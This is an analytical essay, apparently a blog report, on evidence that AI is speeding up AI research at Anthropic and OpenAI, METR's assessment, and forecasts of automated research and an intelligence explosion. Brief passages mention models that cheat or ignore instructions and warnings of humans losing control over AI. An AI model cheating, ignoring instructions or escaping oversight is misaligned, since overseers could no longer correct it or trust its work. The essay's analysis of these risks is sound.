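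METR has since relied partly on surveys. In the survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, while their median estimate was that it made them three times as fast. These answers are compatible because somebody who builds three data displays in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but the second and third may add little value. Looking back, the same workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the trial from early that year, although the trial involved different people and different work.

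That month, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions.

### Why eight times more code isn't eight times more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

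Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies for research. In his simplest model, a researcher's uplift is

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *M* is how many times more code she produces and *β* is the share of her time that she spent on coding before AI. If she spent half her time coding and now produces eight times as much code, her uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of her work at all. He chose the value of one half because most people he asked thought it reasonable, and he is quite uncertain about it.

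One objection is that the rest of her work could be a strict bottleneck. If research needs code and thought in fixed proportions, and each used to take half her time, she can at most double her output, which would take only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either a lot of the extra code has little value or it can partly replace other work. For example, she could try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

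Kwa checked how much his answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, here between coding and other work. For each value, he calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code:

| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

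The uplift barely changes with *σ* because two effects nearly cancel out. When *σ* is low, extra code is less useful, but coding must have become so fast that researchers have much more time for everything else. When *σ* is high, extra code is more useful, but much of it comes from spending more hours on coding. The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence. It occurs when output has risen about 7.4-fold (*e*²), which is close to Anthropic's figure.

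The model is more sensitive to the value of the code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per finished task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, output has risen only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Some of the code may be for work that nobody would have done by hand. For example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic describes this as work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so it didn't save the company four years of research.

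Code that passes its tests isn't always good enough to use. In March 2026, METR found that open-source maintainers would reject about half of the changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's merged code has met a higher standard, since the company accepted it, but part of the review is now automated.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions, including that researchers divide their time in the way best for research. Researchers may instead write more code because coding with AI is fun.

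A laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do because it also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

laboratory's speed-up = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.5 for researchers makes the laboratory about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are guesses, but the formula shows how engineers could truthfully report large gains while their company's models improved only moderately faster. In its April 2026 report on tests of Claude Mythos Preview (the model's system card), Anthropic said that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

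### What the laboratories have automated

Anthropic has published several other measures of how much of its work Claude does:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May | Directed and reviewed the work |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April | Set the goal and the checks |
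| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | About 26% six months earlier | 76% in May | Supplied the problem |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April | Ran the original research |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February | 26% in August | Supervised |

In the training-code test, Claude must make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude's 52-fold speedup is good evidence that it is superhuman at this kind of optimisation, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its best models 52 times faster. The starting program evidently left a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years optimising the code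 for large training runs.

The test of choosing the next step comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every case, beating the researcher 64% of the time doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the moments stayed the same, though it still relies on Claude as the judge. Claude also judged success in the coding sessions.

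The index of research that Claude "leads" is the closest of these measures to automated research. According to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the term covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, and the company used its own models to rate the work. The quarter of research that Claude leads may not be the most valuable. If people still had to do the other three-quarters without AI, the company could become at most 1.33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI helps with much of that work too, so the real gain may be larger, but most of it would come from AI assisting people.

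OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but it isn't doing independent research.

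The companies chose these measures themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them. The measures also track how much work AI does, which is only indirect evidence of how much faster the models improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined data inside the company and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents, but refused a few requests. METR isn't paid for such work, but the companies give it free access to their models.

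METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to *well-specified* tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers didn't all agree. Most of those on the project believed the twofold figure.

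*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). All three figures lie within METR's confidence interval, so they don't show that progress sped up further between September and November.

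METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with wide uncertainty, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also done so before October 2025, and the growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration.

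Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, or 8 of the additional 10 points, the models would still gain 12 points a year without it. AI would then be making progress 20/12, or about 1.7, times as fast, rather than twice as fast. This is a simplification, because AI was already helping a little during the earlier period. The result matches what Greenblatt's formula gives for Kwa's central estimate, but the agreement only mildly supports either calculation, because both rest on uncertain assumptions.

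Anthropic's staff gave far larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold uplift would make Anthropic almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees.

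The staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing fully autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The main finding is therefore about people working faster with AI, and it can't establish how fast research would go without human researchers.

METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the following 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This matters for the growth model, in which diminishing returns or scarce compute can weaken the feedback loop over time. But METR was not confident in the finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

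### How much of the doubling is real?

The public can't check the most important parts of METR's argument. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. It acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement much more than is ideal, and that even the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

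Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what was causing the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders to judge an important claim mainly from benchmark scores.

Toby Ord has argued that those scores probably reflect a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models. For example, if the old trend was 14 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high would add 26.6 points. If 7 of those points came from a one-off jump, the remaining 19.6 would be only 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's own estimate is roughly 1.4 times, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

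Ord's argument fits the public models well. As the blogger thezvi notes, those models' scores could be read as a single step up at Mythos with no change in the trend before or after it, but the scores of the unreleased models make this harder to believe. METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and without some of the models, and nearly every version gave a figure of about two. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish. If so, Ord's objection weakens METR's public case but does not refute its unpublished reasons, which nobody outside the project can assess.

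Estimates of the speed-up also depend on the choice of baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic's speed-up is also smaller when measured against rivals' models than against its own earlier ones. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely fitted to the benchmarks.

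AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which use a technique developed by people to learn to work through a problem before answering. A similar advance could have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, though METR doubted that a single breakthrough could keep it going for a year.

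The strongest public evidence that AI is the main cause is the timing. The speed-up seems to have begun in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Several researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up their area, and one described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. But other changes at Anthropic in the same months would also fit the timing, and METR's 2025 trial gives reason for caution about the researchers' impressions.

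The AECI could also misrepresent progress outside benchmarks. It mostly covers work that is easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, so it may exaggerate gains in messier work. It may miss some improvements too. METR pointed out that mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even though AI had begun to solve famous problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

The public evidence seems to best support a true speed-up by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, with AI assistance as a large and perhaps the main cause. The unpublished evidence may justify METR's higher central estimate.

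### Anthropic's own threshold

These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development once AI enables the company to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in this assessment because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

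METR also reviewed the private version of that report and Anthropic's other data. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's numbers, according to Rodriguez, but the estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish this from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

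Anthropic has since said in an IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold, given its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The analysis doesn't seem to have appeared by the start of December.

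Dario Amodei published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote in it that AI can't yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches, a critic of Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it waits.

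### When agents do the research themselves

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI could do research without a person directing each step, and they had very different results.

In April, Anthropic reported on agents that worked as automated alignment researchers. *Alignment* research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem that people will face if AI becomes more capable than they are. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. Their score was

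(strong model's result − weak supervisor's result) / (best possible result − weak supervisor's result)

A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 50%. Two human researchers scored about 23% in roughly a week. The agents scored 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

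This is an impressive result for AI working without detailed direction, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. This let the agents quickly test many ideas, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Their success didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, possibly because their methods suited the small test better than the underlying problem.

The other experiment, by Kirgis and colleagues and cited by Salvaggio, did not give the agents a score to maximise. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the agents' work and rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

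The agents' weakness was in judgement, not engineering. A human researcher working with them could have noticed that an approach was failing and told them to try something else. That would make them useful assistants even though they failed as independent researchers. This is consistent with METR's finding that most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from assistance.

The original authors had worked on the same questions, so they may have been unusually demanding judges. The agents used weaker models than the unreleased ones METR examined in the autumn, and later models may do better. But a higher score on well-specified tasks would be poor evidence of that, because the agents in this experiment could already do the well-specified part of the work.

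## What do researchers and companies expect next, and when?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run experiments but often didn't recognise when an approach had failed. Forecasts of automated AI research depend largely on how soon AI will acquire this kind of judgement and how much of that research requires it.

### Company targets

OpenAI has the most definite target. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The researcher would handle entire projects on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the date as March 2028 and describes a system that advances AI research "under human supervision". This is a less demanding target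 than building an AI that creates its successor without human involvement.

OpenAI bases its expectations mostly on trends in how its staff work. By mid-August 2026, coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. The typical researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. But running time doesn't measure output, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures. It also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it would slow down or stop if it couldn't make its systems safe enough.

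In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which was sceptical of the forecast. Anthropic's definition included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including computer science. On 30 November 2026, Amodei acknowledged that AI can't yet build its own successor. That is a different standard from Anthropic's definition, but a system as good as the best computer scientists would probably be close to meeting it.

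Google's leaders have been less specific. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors in October that he expected self-improvement to speed up the company's work further over the following 12 months. The blog mixes reporting with speculation, so this is weak evidence of Google's plans.

### Jack Clark's probabilities

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He gave 30% for 2027. He thought somebody might demonstrate this with a smaller model within a year or two.

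He argued that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. If AI can do the engineering, it can keep improving itself without such ideas, although more slowly.

Clark's evidence came mainly from benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a paper's results using its code, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they further train small language models. The best agents' models scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by professional researchers.

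All of these tests supply a goal and a score, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can choose what to research. Clark acknowledged this gap and didn't expect full automation in 2027, because he thought AI research needed some creativity that AI had not yet shown in a major way. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. This strengthens his case somewhat, although checking whether an idea works is unusually easy in mathematics.

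Clark also wrote that if automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. This seems too strong, because his 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance that it won't happen by then even if his reasoning is right, and a long pause or a chip shortage could also delay it past 2028.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027 and AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to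 speed up research less before that point.

Kokotajlo said at the time that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's estimates had always been later than 2027. His new estimate was around 2030, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* ("AI could be 'the last technology that humanity will build'").

The dates soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

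METR's November assessment caused a bigger change in the forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes the forecasters as now expecting a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, able to take over all of AI research, at some point in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, previously had a median of about 2030. The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that trends would accelerate as they did.

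Others also became more alarmed. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. He had long expected gradual progress, but in September he was already warning of a loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

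These statements are not independent evidence, because many of the people know one another and most were reacting to the same report, whose most important data Anthropic had removed. Mother Jones notes that even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The blogger thezvi, who is also worried, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

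### The paper of 28 September 2026

Chan's co-authors on the paper that discusses the returns to research include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Clark. Those who work at AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) ("Researchers call for state control before a possible 'intelligence explosion'").

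The paper's central claim is that if AI automates AI research, years of progress could take months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper calculates that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) ("Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years") notes that at that rate, a year's research would take about five weeks.

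The paper mainly cites other people's forecasts for dates. Some extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. Exame reports that, according to the paper, an intelligence explosion has not begun, but the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point. The paper also lists factors that could slow such an explosion, including shortages of data and compute, and models that cheat or ignore instructions.

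Their main conclusion is that governments should prepare despite the uncertainty. They want auditors inside AI companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, and ways to limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could also make the forecasts wrong by delaying an automated researcher that would otherwise have arrived on schedule.

### Slower and sceptical forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), gets much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI had arrived by 2100. Combined with their median, this implies roughly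 a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could automate AI research long before it met the definition. But the definition probably can't explain the whole gap. Somebody who expects automated AI research in 2028 and AGI in 2050 must think that a huge automated research effort would take 22 years to master the remaining occupations.

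Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that AI needs to learn how the physical world works, and that it can't learn this from text alone. Even if he is right, language models might still automate the engineering that Clark describes, and they might help people find the better method that LeCun thinks is necessary.

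Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and called it science-fiction nonsense, according to tportal. In September 2026, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He may be right on both points, but neither is a forecast of when AI will automate AI research.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects that self-improving systems would also have to improve their hardware and be tested in the real world. Both take time, because companies have to build chip factories and many experiments can't run faster than the processes they study. His objection is strong against claims that AI will soon master every kind of work, but weaker against the idea that AI could repeatedly improve its own software, since a company can test a new training method on computers it already owns.

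### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about their predictions and the reasons for them. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

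They agreed more about the direction of progress than about how far it would go. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then does parts of the research and finally completes whole projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release AI that can do this research, half expected companies to keep it to themselves and a fifth expected them to release it. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they were split on whether governments or companies should set "red lines" that would trigger a strong response.

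Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder. One PhD student pointed out that people often can't tell in advance that an idea will transform the field, so it is difficult to test whether an AI is good at finding such ideas. Two participants thought the bottleneck was recognising bad ideas.

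The split may come partly from what each group sees and what its workplace encourages. Company researchers can use unreleased models, and one had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. But their managers also encourage discussion of an intelligence explosion, and the companies benefit if investors believe in rapid progress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which someone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like a "crackpot".

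The study can't show how common these opinions are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the researchers sought out people who had worked on the subject or were recommended by other participants. They also used Claude to sort the participants' positions. The interviews ended just before October 2025, when Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

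### The record of earlier forecasts

I. J. Good's predictions about AI were far too early. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to design its own successor would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Recent forecasting errors have often been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula gives a laboratory's speed-up, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was about a twofold speed-up, and its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

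Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* is the best-known success. *Introducing AI 2027* calls it largely right about the following four years, with a few errors, though that essay's writer helped with *AI 2027* and so isn't neutral. Kokotajlo expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted an increase in AI propaganda that didn't happen. People remember a successful forecast more readily than the failures published at the same time, which makes any one success less impressive.

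This record is not a strong reason to trust either side's dates. Good was wrong about when machines would surpass people at everything, whereas the recent underestimates mostly concern test scores and the speed of research at one company. An expert can be wrong about next year's benchmarks and still be right that AI will take decades to master every occupation. Kokotajlo's success over four years is only modest evidence about an intelligence explosion, because nobody has observed one. OpenAI announced its research intern on time, but the company itself defined what counted as one and judged the result.

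### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the disagreement is about definitions:

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over all of AI research | 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | Leading model that trains its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
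| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

OpenAI could meet its target years before Clark's milestone is reached, because a person would still supervise the research under OpenAI's target. By contrast, AI Futures and Clark have similar milestones, so they disagree mainly about likelihood.

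People also interpret the same evidence differently. At a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants disagreed about whether AI's growing use in AI research was a step towards full automation or an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More data about Anthropic's speed-up could narrow this disagreement, but one sceptic quoted by Mother Jones objected that METR's public report "is missing too much".

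People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about what follows from it. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace of progress. At a steady 1.4 times that pace, it is a little over four years away, and at a steady two times, three years. If the pace is double now and keeps doubling every year, AI reaches the milestone in about 19 months. In this example, assuming that progress keeps accelerating moves the date about as much as raising the estimate of today's pace from 1.4 to 2 times the old one.

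The timing also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which Toby Ord calls the *generation time* in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If every round needed a three-month training run, only five rounds would fit between December 2026 and March 2028. Changes to scaffolds and training code can come much faster, so forecasters who expect most of the gains to come from such changes have reason to expect earlier dates.
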